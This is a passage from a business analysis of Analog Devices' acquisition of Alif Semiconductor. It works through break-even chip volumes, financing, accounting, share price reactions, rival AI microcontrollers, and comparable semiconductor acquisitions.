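- Running the business costs $65 million a year. That would pay for 200 people at $250,000 each and leave $15 million for masks and other development costs.

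chips per year = (required profit + operating costs) ÷ (price × gross margin)

Dividing $200 million by $2 gives 100 million chips a year. They would bring in $400 million, slightly less than the $429.4 million that ADI's consumer business earned in one quarter, according to Faisal. Alif's operating margin would be 34%, compared with 38.6% for ADI as a whole in fiscal 2026. Those figures are ambitious but not absurd for a new line of microcontrollers.

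The table shows how many million chips ADI would have to sell each year at other prices and required returns.

| Average chip price | 8% return | 10% return | 12% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 173 | 200 | 227 |
| $4 | 87 | 100 | 114 |
| $8 | 43 | 50 | 57 |

The price of the chip matters far more than the exact return. The customers who buy the most chips also pay the least for each. A large maker of earbuds might order tens of millions a year, but it would negotiate hard on price. Industrial customers pay more but order fewer. ADI would need 2,000 manufacturers, each building 50,000 devices a year, to sell 100 million chips. Even at $8 per chip, it would need 1,000 such manufacturers.

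The size of the whole microcontroller market is a weak argument for the price. The Next Web argues that the price makes sense because the market runs to billions of units. If manufacturers buy 10 billion microcontrollers a year, for example, Alif would need to supply only 1% of them. But most microcontrollers do simple jobs, such as reading buttons or controlling a fan, and will never run a neural network. If one in twenty needs to, the relevant market is 500 million chips, and Alif would need a 20% share to sell the same number.

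The calculation also assumes that sales start at once. If Alif instead brings in nothing for three years while ADI pays its operating costs, ADI's investment grows to about $2.0 billion, with a 10% return on everything spent, and ADI then needs to sell 133 million chips a year. This case is pessimistic, because the chips were already in production and some sales will arrive sooner. Still, ADI's experience with Maxim suggests that a delay of about three years is realistic for most of the extra business.

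Alif could also fail. If ADI gives it only a 50% chance of success and expects to recover nothing from a failure, Alif would have to earn twice as much when it succeeds to justify the price. That would mean selling 168 million chips a year, even without a delay.

Sales of other ADI parts could considerably reduce the number of Alif chips needed. If each Alif chip led to analog sales that earned ADI an extra $1 of gross profit, 67 million chips would be enough. ADI could count only parts that the customer would not have bought anyway. Since customers can easily mix suppliers, this extra dollar is probably the most uncertain number in the calculation.

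### Where the money came from

Analog Devices (2026) called the deal an "all-cash transaction", which means the sellers were paid in cash but doesn't show where ADI got the money. ADI could afford it. Fiscal 2026 revenue was $15.2 billion, and free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on buildings and equipment, was $5.5 billion. The upfront payment was about 9% of that revenue and 25% of that free cash flow. It was a slightly larger share of free cash flow when ADI signed in September, because the figure for the latest twelve months was then $4.9 billion, according to the August results from Analog Devices (2026).

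But ADI returned $5.4 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2026, nearly all of the year's free cash flow, according to *Analog Devices Just Plunged After Earnings. Is Its Dividend Now a Bargain?* (Lange, 2026). It also paid $1.5 billion for Empower in July. The money for Alif therefore had to come from savings, borrowing or later cash flow.

Analog Devices had enough cash to buy Alif. According to its quarterly report, it held $2.17 billion in cash and equivalents on 1 August, after it had paid for Empower. At the end of the fiscal year, shortly before the deal closed, its cash and short-term investments totaled $5.2 billion.

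Lange also reports $1.34 billion of new debt due within a year. This nearly matches Alif's price, but that may be a coincidence. ADI's free cash flow for the year fell about $1.4 billion short of covering its payments to shareholders and the purchase of Empower, so the debt could equally have covered that shortfall. Some of the debt could also be older debt that is now due within a year.

ADI also had a $3 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw on and repay as it likes, according to Analog Devices' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). ADI arranged it on 2 July, five days before completing the Empower purchase and two months before announcing the Alif deal. Large companies usually keep such a facility for emergencies, so its existence does not show that ADI borrowed to buy Alif.

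The price can be judged against what ADI would have gained by spending the same money on its own shares, as it did with $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026. At October's market value, $1.35 billion would have bought back about 0.7% of the company. That would have raised the year's adjusted earnings of $13.05 per share by 0.7%, or 9 cents. To match that, Alif would have to add about $45 million a year after tax, much less than the $135 million before tax in the calculation above. But ADI's share price was high because investors expected its earnings to grow, so Alif's earnings would also have to grow to keep matching the buyback.

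### How Alif will appear in the accounts

ADI's fiscal 2026 results include none of Alif's sales, because the year ended before the deal closed. From November on, ADI has to include Alif's sales and costs. It also has to divide the purchase price among what it bought, such as chip designs, customer relationships and equipment, at their estimated values. Accountants call the remainder goodwill.

Suppose ADI values the designs at $500 million and expects to use them for ten years. It would then record a $50 million expense each year without paying out more cash. The other $850 million, if it were all goodwill, would add no yearly expense. But ADI must check regularly whether the business is still worth what its books show, and write down the goodwill if it isn't. A large write-down would be the clearest public sign that ADI had paid too much.

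Like most chipmakers, ADI also publishes adjusted earnings, which leave out many costs of acquisitions. According to Faisal's figures, its reported earnings were 66 cents a share lower than its adjusted earnings in the fourth quarter. ADI forecast a gap of 80 cents for the following quarter. With about 485 million shares, the additional 14 cents comes to roughly $68 million.

Some of this may be the first sign of Alif in ADI's accounts, but the expense for chip designs in the example above would explain only $12.5 million a quarter before tax. Fees and staff payments connected with the closing could also contribute, as could items unrelated to Alif.

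Alif's revenue may never be visible in ADI's results, because ADI divides its sales by market and Alif's customers belong to several of them. According to 中财网's *ADI数据中心AI需求井喷 2027资本开支大增备长期拐点* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November results, ADI will also start reporting data centres separately in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and move its wireless business into the industrial category. A rise in industrial sales will then be even harder to trace to Alif.

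### What the share price shows

Neither The Next Web nor Electronic Design mentioned any move in ADI's shares when they covered the announcement in September. A reaction to the deal would have been hard to detect. Even if investors had thought Alif worthless, the loss of $1.35 billion would have justified a fall of only about $2.80 a share, or 0.7%, and ADI's shares can easily move that much on a day without news.

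The shares fell sharply on 4 November, the first trading day after ADI announced that the purchase was complete. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Analog Devices (ADI) Sheds 6% in One Session, Erasing $12 Billion* (2026) gives no cause. The announcement is an unlikely one, because investors had known the price for eight weeks and had expected the deal to close by the end of the year. The $12 billion fall in market value was also nine times the upfront payment. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the shares were up about 6% five days later, during a general rally in analog chipmakers.

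ADI's shares fell much further on 24 November, when the company published its fourth-quarter results. They closed at $312.95, down 17.37% from $378.75. This took about $32 billion off ADI's market value, or 24 times what it had paid upfront for Alif.

The quarter itself was excellent. Revenue rose 42% to $4.37 billion, and adjusted earnings of $4.06 a share beat the $3.88 that analysts expected. Lange attributes the fall to the outlook and to ADI's spending plans:

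| | Latest result | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $4.37 billion | $4.4 billion, plus or minus $150 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.06 | $3.82, plus or minus $0.20 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 52.3% | about 50.5% |
| Yearly capital spending | $0.7 billion | $1.6–1.9 billion |

ADI also expected consumer revenue to fall by 10% to 15% and automotive revenue to fall slightly. It said about 30% of its revenue came from businesses where demand was above its long-term trend, including data centres, defence and test equipment. An investor could reasonably conclude that profits were near a peak. 中财网 describes the revenue forecast more favourably, as better than ADI's usual seasonal pattern.

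This was the first outlook that Alif could affect, because ADI completed the purchase at the start of the quarter. ADI did not say how much revenue or cost it expected from Alif, but the effect was almost certainly small. Even if Alif sold $100 million of chips a year, it would add only $25 million to the quarter, a sixth of the $150 million that ADI allowed for error in either direction. If Alif had no revenue and cost $65 million a year, as in the break-even calculation, it would lower the operating margin by 0.4 percentage points, compared with the 1.8-point drop that ADI expected.

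The planned capital spending also has no obvious connection with the deal. According to 中财网, ADI wants to expand its own clean rooms and its capacity for the later stages of production, whereas outside factories make Alif's chips. The summary mentions Alif only as one of two purchases that strengthened ADI's product range. These accounts of the results give no reason to blame Alif for any part of the fall.

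### Buying instead of building

The best argument for the price is that ADI could not have developed the same chips by 2026 with the same money. Alif took seven years to produce two generations of Ensemble and the Balletto line. ADI's experience with microcontrollers might have made it quicker, but it would still have had to design and test the chips, correct the mistakes and write the software.

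Suppose this would have taken ADI five years and $300 million. By buying Alif, it paid $1.05 billion more to start five years earlier. If an early start only meant collecting the same profits sooner, Alif would have to earn an average of $210 million a year during those five years to make up the difference. That seems very unlikely, since most customers would spend the first few years designing their products.

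The argument is stronger if customers who choose another chip in the meantime keep it for ten or fifteen years to avoid rewriting their software. By arriving five years late, ADI would then lose some customers for much longer than five years. The high price is therefore much easier to defend if most manufacturers will choose their first chip with an NPU before 2031.

ADI also avoided the risk that its own project would fail. A new chip can turn out to use too much power, or need another set of masks and most of another year. If each $300 million project had an even chance of success, ADI would spend an average of $600 million to get one that worked. Alif's chips already existed, and independent researchers had measured one of them. Before signing, ADI could test the chips, talk to customers and read Alif's accounts.

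ADI's record with Maxim gives some reason to think it can sell another company's products. According to 中财网, the extra sales from that merger reached about $900 million in fiscal 2026, and ADI expects to pass its $1 billion target in 2027. In the break-even example, Alif needs $400 million in revenue, less than half the 2026 figure for Maxim, but Maxim came with a large base of existing customers.

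ADI may also be able to charge more than Alif could. It says its new products sell for more than four times the industry's average price. If it could raise the average price of an Alif chip from $4 to $8 and keep the same gross margin, it would need to sell only half as many. But such a premium would be harder to charge for Alif's chips. Many of ADI's analog parts have few close substitutes, while a customer who finds an Alif chip too expensive can look for another microcontroller with an Arm core and an Arm NPU.

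Robots are a more speculative source of demand. ADI expects humanoid and autonomous robots to need up to ten times as many of its chips as traditional robots. If each robot used 20 Alif chips, one for every major joint, it would still take 5 million robots a year to reach 100 million chips. Robots could become a good market for Alif, but they can't justify the price by themselves any time soon.

### Cheap chips with licensed cores

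The most serious doubt about the price is how much profit each chip will make. Rivals can license the same Arm cores and NPUs and offer similar speed. If competition reduced the gross margin from 50% to 40%, ADI would have to sell 125 million chips a year instead of 100 million. At a 60% margin, 83 million would be enough.

Alif's own technology, such as its power management, is worth a premium only if customers notice a benefit, like longer battery life, and no rival offers nearly the same benefit at a lower price.

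Licensing also keeps ADI's operating costs down, but the break-even calculation depends more on the average chip price. Cutting operating costs from $65 million to $45 million a year would reduce the required sales by 10 million chips, while a fall in the average price from $4 to $3 would increase the required sales by 33 million.

Alif's sales are unknown, so it is impossible to judge how much they would have to grow to reach 100 million chips a year. Alif could plausibly get there within a few years if it already sells 40 million, but if it sells 2 million it would need to grow fiftyfold, and ADI would be paying almost entirely for customers that Alif did not yet have.

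ADI's managers presumably knew the true number when they agreed to the price, which is some evidence that the price is justified. But companies with full access to a seller's accounts overpay fairly often, especially when they fear that a rival will buy the business.

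## Rival chips and comparable purchases

Alif Semiconductor acknowledged in *Who wins in the race to make AI MCUs?* (2025) that all the leading microcontroller makers now offer chips with some AI capability. Analog Devices therefore bought one of many suppliers and had other ways to get a similar chip.

### Rival microcontrollers

The table compares the E8, Alif's largest chip, with one chip from each of six established makers. The rows for NXP, Infineon, Renesas, Texas Instruments (TI) and Silicon Labs give specifications from around each chip's launch, so newer versions may differ. Peak rates are in billions of operations a second.

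| Chip | NPU | Peak rate | Program memory (MB) | SRAM (MB) | Radio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alif Ensemble E8 | Arm Ethos-U85, two Ethos-U55s | 204 for each of the two larger NPUs | 5.5 | 9.75 | none | launched 2025 |
| STMicroelectronics STM32N6 | ST's own | 600 | external | 4.2 | none | active |
| NXP MCX N947 | NXP's own | 4.8 | 2 | 0.5 | none | launched 2024 |
| Infineon PSOC Edge E84 | Arm Ethos-U55 | about 100 | 0.5 | over 5 | none | announced 2024 |
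| Renesas RA8P1 | Arm Ethos-U55 | 256 | up to 1 | 2 | none | launched 2025 |
| TI TMS320F28P55x | TI's own | 0.6–1.2 | 1.1 | 0.13 | none | launched 2024 |
| Silicon Labs EFR32MG24 | Silicon Labs' own | no comparable figure | 1.5 | 0.25 | Bluetooth LE, 802.15.4 | launched 2022 |

The STM32N6 is probably the E8's strongest rival. According to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0*, the chip's Cortex-M55 runs at 800 MHz, twice the speed of the E8's faster M55. It also has a graphics processor and a circuit that compresses video, while the E8 can only compress still pictures. But the STM32N6 has no Cortex-A cores, so it cannot run standard Linux, and it needs a separate memory chip for its program and network weights. A manufacturer of very small devices may prefer the E8 because it holds these on the same chip.

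ST also planned to sell a version of the STM32N6 without the NPU, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6*. ST evidently expected some customers to want a fast microcontroller without needing to run neural networks on it.

TI's chip mainly controls motors and power converters, and its NPU is hundreds of times slower than the E8's on paper. But the small keyword network described earlier needs only 5.3 million operations, which would take 9 milliseconds at the TI chip's rated speed. A network of that size is enough for many motor monitors, and a customer who already controls the motor with a TI chip has little reason to add one from Alif.

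Silicon Labs' chip is the only one in the table with a radio, so it competes most directly with Alif's Balletto. Balletto has up to 2 MB of SRAM, eight times as much as Silicon Labs' chip, and a far more powerful NPU. Silicon Labs has many more smart-home customers than Alif.

### Why the peak rates do not compare directly

Future Electronics, a distributor, lists 288 multiply-accumulates (MACs) per cycle and a clock of up to 1 GHz for ST's NPU. That makes 576 billion operations a second, which ST rounds up to 600 billion. The E8's Ethos-U85 performs 256 MACs per cycle at 400 MHz. ST's NPU has only 12.5% more multipliers, so most of its lead comes from its clock, which is 2.5 times as fast. A faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, which uses more energy for each operation.

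Chipmakers also differ in what they include in their speed figures. Peddie's *Alif AL/ML MCU with NPU* gives Alif's newer chips "450-plus" billion operations a second, the total for all three NPUs. A single network normally runs on one NPU at a time, so a customer with one camera and one network can use at most 204 billion operations a second. The total is more relevant to a device that processes sound and video at once.

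The share of its peak that a chip can use matters just as much. If ST's NPU used 20% of its multipliers on some network and Alif's used 60%, Alif's would be slightly faster, at 123 billion operations a second against 115 billion. The real shares depend on the network, the memory and the compiler. In the tests by Millar and colleagues, NXP's chip took only 28% longer to run an image network than a Himax chip with a U55, although the U55 almost certainly had a peak several times higher.

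### What rivals can copy

Alif, Infineon, Renesas and Himax all license the Ethos-U55. Ambiq, an American maker of very low-power chips, has licensed the newer U85, which Alif was the first to put in a microcontroller. According to TechInsights' *Atomiq Spotlights Ambiq’s Sub-Threshold Pivot to Ambient AI* (2026), Ambiq's new Atomiq chip runs its neural networks mainly on a U85 and uses a Cortex-M55 for control; Alif's E4 also has both designs.

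A rival with these licences gets the same supported operations as Alif, including those that transformers need. It also gets Arm's compiler and libraries. In *Alif Enables Generative AI on a Microcontroller with Its Second-Generation Ensemble Chips*, Alif cited the "widely supported broad ecosystem" of Arm's NPU as one reason for choosing it.

Chips that use the U85 can still differ, because Arm offers it in versions with 128 to 2,048 MACs per cycle and each chipmaker chooses the version, the clock speed and the memory around it. Any licensee can make the same choices, so if customers want a U85 twice as large as Alif's, a rival can get one from Arm as easily as ADI can.

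The power design is harder to copy, and it can matter more than the NPU in a battery-powered device. In the earlier doorbell example, the battery lasted 51 days with the E8. Halving the energy of each inference would extend that to about 52 days, while halving the power the chip uses to listen would extend it to 95. A rival with the same NPU but a much better listening mode would easily win that customer.

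Ambiq competes with Alif on energy use. The energy a digital circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.8 to 0.4 volts saves three-quarters of that energy. Ambiq runs parts of its chips close to or below the threshold voltage, at which transistors normally turn on. The circuits still work at these voltages, but slowly, and small differences in temperature or manufacturing change their speed a lot. Ambiq has spent many years learning to deal with these problems. Alif instead switches off large regions of the chip and uses a low-leakage manufacturing process. It is impossible to say which approach saves more energy without testing both companies' chips on the same task.

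Alif's integration of several cores on one chip is another advantage that takes time to reproduce. Before Alif's first chips went into production, TechInsights' *Alif MCUs Combine Arm Cortex and Ethos* described a crowded market in which Arm's NPU was still unproven. TechInsights considered the combination of cores Alif's main difference from its competitors, because one chip could prepare the data, run the neural network, process the result and run an operating system. That still seems right, since none of the six rivals in the table can run standard Linux, though several of their makers sell separate processors that can.

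Established chipmakers have an advantage over Alif in software and customers. Many engineers already know ST's tools for its older microcontrollers, and the tools for the STM32N6 belong to the same family. Licensing Arm's designs did not give Alif a similar base of experienced users. ADI can help with sales staff and industrial customers, but it has never had a microcontroller business as large as ST's.

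### Alif's head start

Alif Semiconductor was wrong to claim that it had AI in its portfolio before every other microcontroller maker. By its own account, it announced Ensemble "as early as 2021", but Maxim had launched the MAX78000 in October 2020. ADI now owns both product lines.

Alif also claimed to have shipped its first generation "in volume ever since", but TechInsights reported before production began that Alif planned to start in the second half of 2023. If Alif kept to that schedule, it began production at most about a year and a half before ST launched the STM32N6 in December 2024, although it had longer than that to work with early customers.

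Alif's lead with the U85 may be even shorter. It launched its second generation of chips in August 2025, and TechInsights was describing Ambiq's U85 chip ten months later.

### Software: Qualcomm and Edge Impulse

The Next Web called Qualcomm's purchase of Edge Impulse "a comparable move" to ADI's, but Edge Impulse runs a cloud service and does not make chips. Companies use the service to train neural networks on sensor data and shrink them to fit small devices. According to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires edge AI development startup Edge Impulse* (2025), Edge Impulse had raised $54 million and claimed more than 170,000 developers. The companies did not disclose the price, so the deal can't help value Alif.

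Qualcomm's purchase of Edge Impulse, which makes software for training AI models, shows another way to reach customers. Developers usually need a working network before choosing the final chip, so the owner of the training software meets them early and can recommend its own hardware. By January 2026, Qualcomm (2026) counted Edge Impulse among five acquisitions for its connected-device business. Another was Arduino, whose circuit boards are popular with students and hobbyists. In July, Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular, which makes software for running AI models on different kinds of chips.

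These purchases could be awkward for ADI. ABI Research's *Incumbents and Challengers Form a Diverse and Dynamic Ecosystem* mentions that Alif had partnered with Edge Impulse, so some of Alif's customers may have prepared their networks with a tool that Qualcomm, a competitor, now owns. Qualcomm has good reason to keep supporting other companies' chips, because developers would otherwise leave, but it could add new features for its own chips first. ADI's CodeFusion Studio would be a partial substitute if it supported Alif's chips, though it is much less established for training networks.

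### An NPU designer: NXP and Kinara

On 27 October 2025, NXP completed its purchase of Kinara, a Californian designer of NPUs, for $307 million in cash before closing adjustments (NXP, 2025).

Kinara sold discrete NPUs, separate chips that sit beside a main processor. They can run much larger networks than an Alif chip, including models that generate text from pictures, but they use far more power. NXP already made microcontrollers and Linux-capable processors, so it only needed to add the accelerator. NXP described the combined lineup as one of the industry's broadest ranges of edge AI chips.

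ADI's upfront payment for Alif was 4.4 times what NXP paid for Kinara. The difference is more striking because Kinara designed its own NPU, while Alif licensed its NPUs from Arm. Kinara was also older, founded in 2013, and had raised $54 million, according to Data Center Dynamics, so NXP paid 5.7 times its funding. ADI paid up to 19 times Alif's reported funding, which may be understated.

ADI got a more complete product than NXP did when it bought Kinara. A customer can build a device around an Alif chip, but a Kinara chip needs another processor to work with. NXP could sell Kinara's chips together with its own processors, whereas ADI had no modern processor line comparable in size to NXP's to add an NPU to.

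Alif's higher price is evidence that ADI valued the whole microcontroller, and the team that could design the next one, more than the neural hardware. Kinara's price may also have been lower because its chips were selling poorly, but neither company's revenue is public.

### A microcontroller and wireless business: TI and Silicon Labs

On 4 February 2026, Texas Instruments agreed to buy Silicon Labs for $231 a share in cash, which values the company at about $7.5 billion after adding its debts and subtracting its cash (Texas Instruments, 2026). Silicon Labs makes wireless microcontrollers for smart homes, wearables and industrial devices. It got its Gecko family of microcontrollers by buying Energy Micro in 2013 (CNX Software, *Texas Instruments to acquire Silicon Labs*, 2026).

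Texas Instruments (TI) had not completed its purchase of Silicon Labs by early December. The companies expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, and Silicon Labs (2026) still listed its own stock symbol in a September announcement. The American waiting period alone ended 107 days after the deal was announced, on 22 May, according to MLex's *Texas Instruments’ $7.5 billion acquisition of Silicon Labs receives HSR clearance*. ADI announced the completion of its entire purchase of Alif after 55 days, on 3 November. TI and Silicon Labs both sell wireless microcontrollers, so their deal raises more obvious questions about competition than ADI's.

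Texas Instruments agreed to buy Silicon Labs for almost ten times its annual sales, which were roughly $780 million in 2025. At the same ratio, Alif would need sales of about $140 million a year, or 35 million chips at $4 each, to be worth $1.35 billion.

TI also expects to save about $450 million a year within three years of closing, partly by making Silicon Labs' chips in its own factories. Those savings would be a 6% annual return on the price before tax, even if the merger produced no extra sales. ADI announced no comparable target for Alif. Alif is a young company with few costs to cut, and outside factories make its chips with processes that ADI could not easily replace, so ADI's return depends almost entirely on new sales.

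### The late-2026 comparison: onsemi and Synaptics

The most similar large deal was onsemi's purchase of Synaptics. Like ADI, onsemi mainly sells parts that sense and control the physical world, including image sensors and power chips. Synaptics makes touch controllers, wireless chips and Astra, a range of processors and microcontrollers with NPUs. Onsemi's chief executive, Hassane El-Khoury, said on a call about the deal that it would add "connected compute" to its power, sensing and control products (call transcript filed by Synaptics, 2026), and ADI made much the same case for Alif.

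Onsemi first agreed in June to buy Synaptics for shares worth about $7 billion. Synaptics' shareholders would have received 1.35 onsemi shares for each of theirs. In October, a third party made an unsolicited bid for Synaptics, according to Law360's *Onsemi, Synaptics Revise Deal To $5.7B After Alternate Bid*, and the companies switched to a cash price of $123 a share, or about $5.7 billion in total.

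The competing bid led to a lower price, probably because the value of the original offer had fallen along with onsemi's shares. The $123 in cash was worth more than the original offer whenever an onsemi share cost less than $91.11 ($123 divided by 1.35). Evertiq's *Synaptics shareholders approve revised onsemi deal* (2026) reports that 98.34% of the votes cast on 17 November were in favour. The deal is due to close in mid-2027.

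Synaptics had revenue of about $1.1 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2025, so onsemi is paying about five times annual sales. Alif would need sales of roughly $250 million a year to justify its price at that ratio. But the two businesses are very different. El-Khoury called Astra "a small portion of the revenue", though he thought it was growing by about 25% a year, compared with the 9% to 11% that analysts expected for Synaptics as a whole. Synaptics' older products bring in cash that can pay for Astra's development. Alif has no such business, so ADI has to fund its development from other sources.

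| Buyer and target | Main thing bought | Price | Price ÷ annual revenue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm, Edge Impulse | Training software | not disclosed | unknown | completed |
| NXP, Kinara | Discrete NPUs | $307 million | unknown | completed |
| TI, Silicon Labs | Wireless microcontrollers | $7.5 billion | almost 10 | expected to close in the first half of 2027 |
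| onsemi, Synaptics | Edge processors, wireless and touch chips | $5.7 billion | about 5 | expected to close in mid-2027 |
| ADI, Alif | Microcontrollers with NPUs | $1.35 billion, plus up to $200 million | unknown | completed |

Microchip also agreed in July 2026 to buy Hailo, which designs NPUs for cameras and robots. According to Evertiq's *Microchip Technology signs definitive agreement to acquire Hailo* (2026), the purchase is meant to expand Microchip's range of processors for edge devices. The deal resembles NXP's purchase of Kinara more than ADI's of Alif, because Microchip was already a large microcontroller maker.

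### Did ADI pay more or less than others?

ADI paid far more for Alif than NXP did for Kinara, but it got a full line of microcontrollers. The price was about 18% of TI's price for Silicon Labs and 24% of onsemi's for Synaptics, but Silicon Labs and Synaptics had hundreds of products and large, publicly reported revenues.

ADI probably paid a higher multiple of revenue than either TI or onsemi. Alif would have had to sell at least 35 million chips a year at $4 each to match the multiple TI agreed to, which would be a lot for a company that had named hardly any customers. Even a high multiple would look cheap in a few years if Alif's sales grew tenfold. The comparison with Kinara is less favourable to ADI, because Kinara, like Alif, was a young company without a large established business, and NXP paid much less for it. That suggests good neural hardware alone was not worth $1 billion.

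The strongest argument for ADI's purchase is that it is a cheap way into microcontrollers. An established business with its own radios, software and customers would have cost several billion dollars, and TI had already agreed to buy one of the few that were small enough to be affordable. ADI got newer chips for less money, but it has to find most of the customers itself.

### Buying against building

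ST designed its own NPU. Infineon and Renesas licensed one from Arm and built the rest of the chip themselves. NXP designed a small NPU for its microcontrollers and bought Kinara to get NPUs for larger networks.

ADI could also have licensed the U85 and the Cortex cores directly from Arm for a small fraction of $1.35 billion, and it already had engineers who designed microcontrollers. But a licence would not have included a finished chip or the team that had built it, so ADI paid mainly to save development time.

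El-Khoury made a stronger argument for buying. He said that adding AI to a traditional microcontroller is very different from starting with a design made for AI and adding the rest. He ran Cypress, a microcontroller maker, before joining onsemi, so he knows the older approach well, but he was also defending a $7 billion purchase. The STM32N6 is good evidence against this argument, because ST developed it within a traditional microcontroller family and it has a higher peak rate than any of Alif's NPUs. Renesas and Infineon also added Arm's NPU to their existing ranges.

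Those companies started with large microcontroller businesses, which onsemi and ADI did not have. An analyst on the call asked El-Khoury whether this put onsemi at a disadvantage, and he replied that the deal was "not a plugging-a-hole". Morra (2026), in *onsemi to Buy Synaptics in $7 Billion Deal*, nevertheless describes the deal as filling a gap in onsemi's products. Companies that were already strong in microcontrollers tended to develop or license their NPUs, while onsemi and ADI, which specialized in sensors and power, bought whole processor businesses.

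A sale can also give the seller wider distribution. Synaptics' chief executive, Rahul Patel, said on the call that his company might have built the distribution it needed over the next two to three years, but would have onsemi's on the first day. Alif had a bigger distribution problem, because its chips could suit thousands of small industrial manufacturers and a start-up cannot afford to send engineers to all of them.

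### Is the field consolidating?

If the two pending deals close, chipmakers will have spent about $14.9 billion on Kinara, Silicon Labs, Synaptics and Alif in less than two years. In *Onsemi's Synaptics acquisition intensifies competition for physical AI leadership*, Liu (2026) sees a worldwide race to build broader edge AI platforms. In this view, customers increasingly want a tested combination of sensor, processor, radio and software, and a company selling only one of these will lose out.

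Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*, compares independent AI chip companies to players in a game of "musical chairs". The comparison also fits the buyers, because each purchase leaves fewer good targets, which raises the price of the next one. The rival bid for Synaptics shows that at least two companies wanted the same business. ADI may have paid more for Alif because it expected someone else to make an offer, though neither company has said so.

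There is also good reason to think small specialists can still compete. In March 2025, ABI Research described a diverse field of incumbents and challengers. One of those challengers, Syntiant, had started with AI chips and then bought a microphone business from Knowles, the reverse of ADI's approach. Ambiq raised money on the stock market in July 2025 instead of selling itself. The Next Web also points to Axelera, an edge AI chip specialist backed by Samsung.

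Licensed and open designs make it easier for other companies to build competing chips. A new company can license Arm's NPU, as Alif did, and avoid years of work on a compiler. Synaptics uses the Coral NPU, a design Google has published for anyone to use. Open software also makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Qualcomm said Modular's "open ecosystem mission" would continue after the purchase, but an owner that sells chips may not give every competitor's hardware equal attention.

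Recent events support the consolidation view more strongly. Of the challengers that ABI Research described, NXP has since bought Kinara, ADI has bought Alif, and Qualcomm owns Edge Impulse. But consolidation does not necessarily leave customers with less choice. A manufacturer that wants a microcontroller with an Arm NPU can still get one from Infineon, Renesas, Himax or ADI, and move its neural network between their chips with fairly little work. The main obstacle for new companies is reaching enough customers, so many will probably follow Alif's example and develop a chip with licensed parts, find a few early customers, and sell themselves to a larger company, which could be ADI or one of its competitors.
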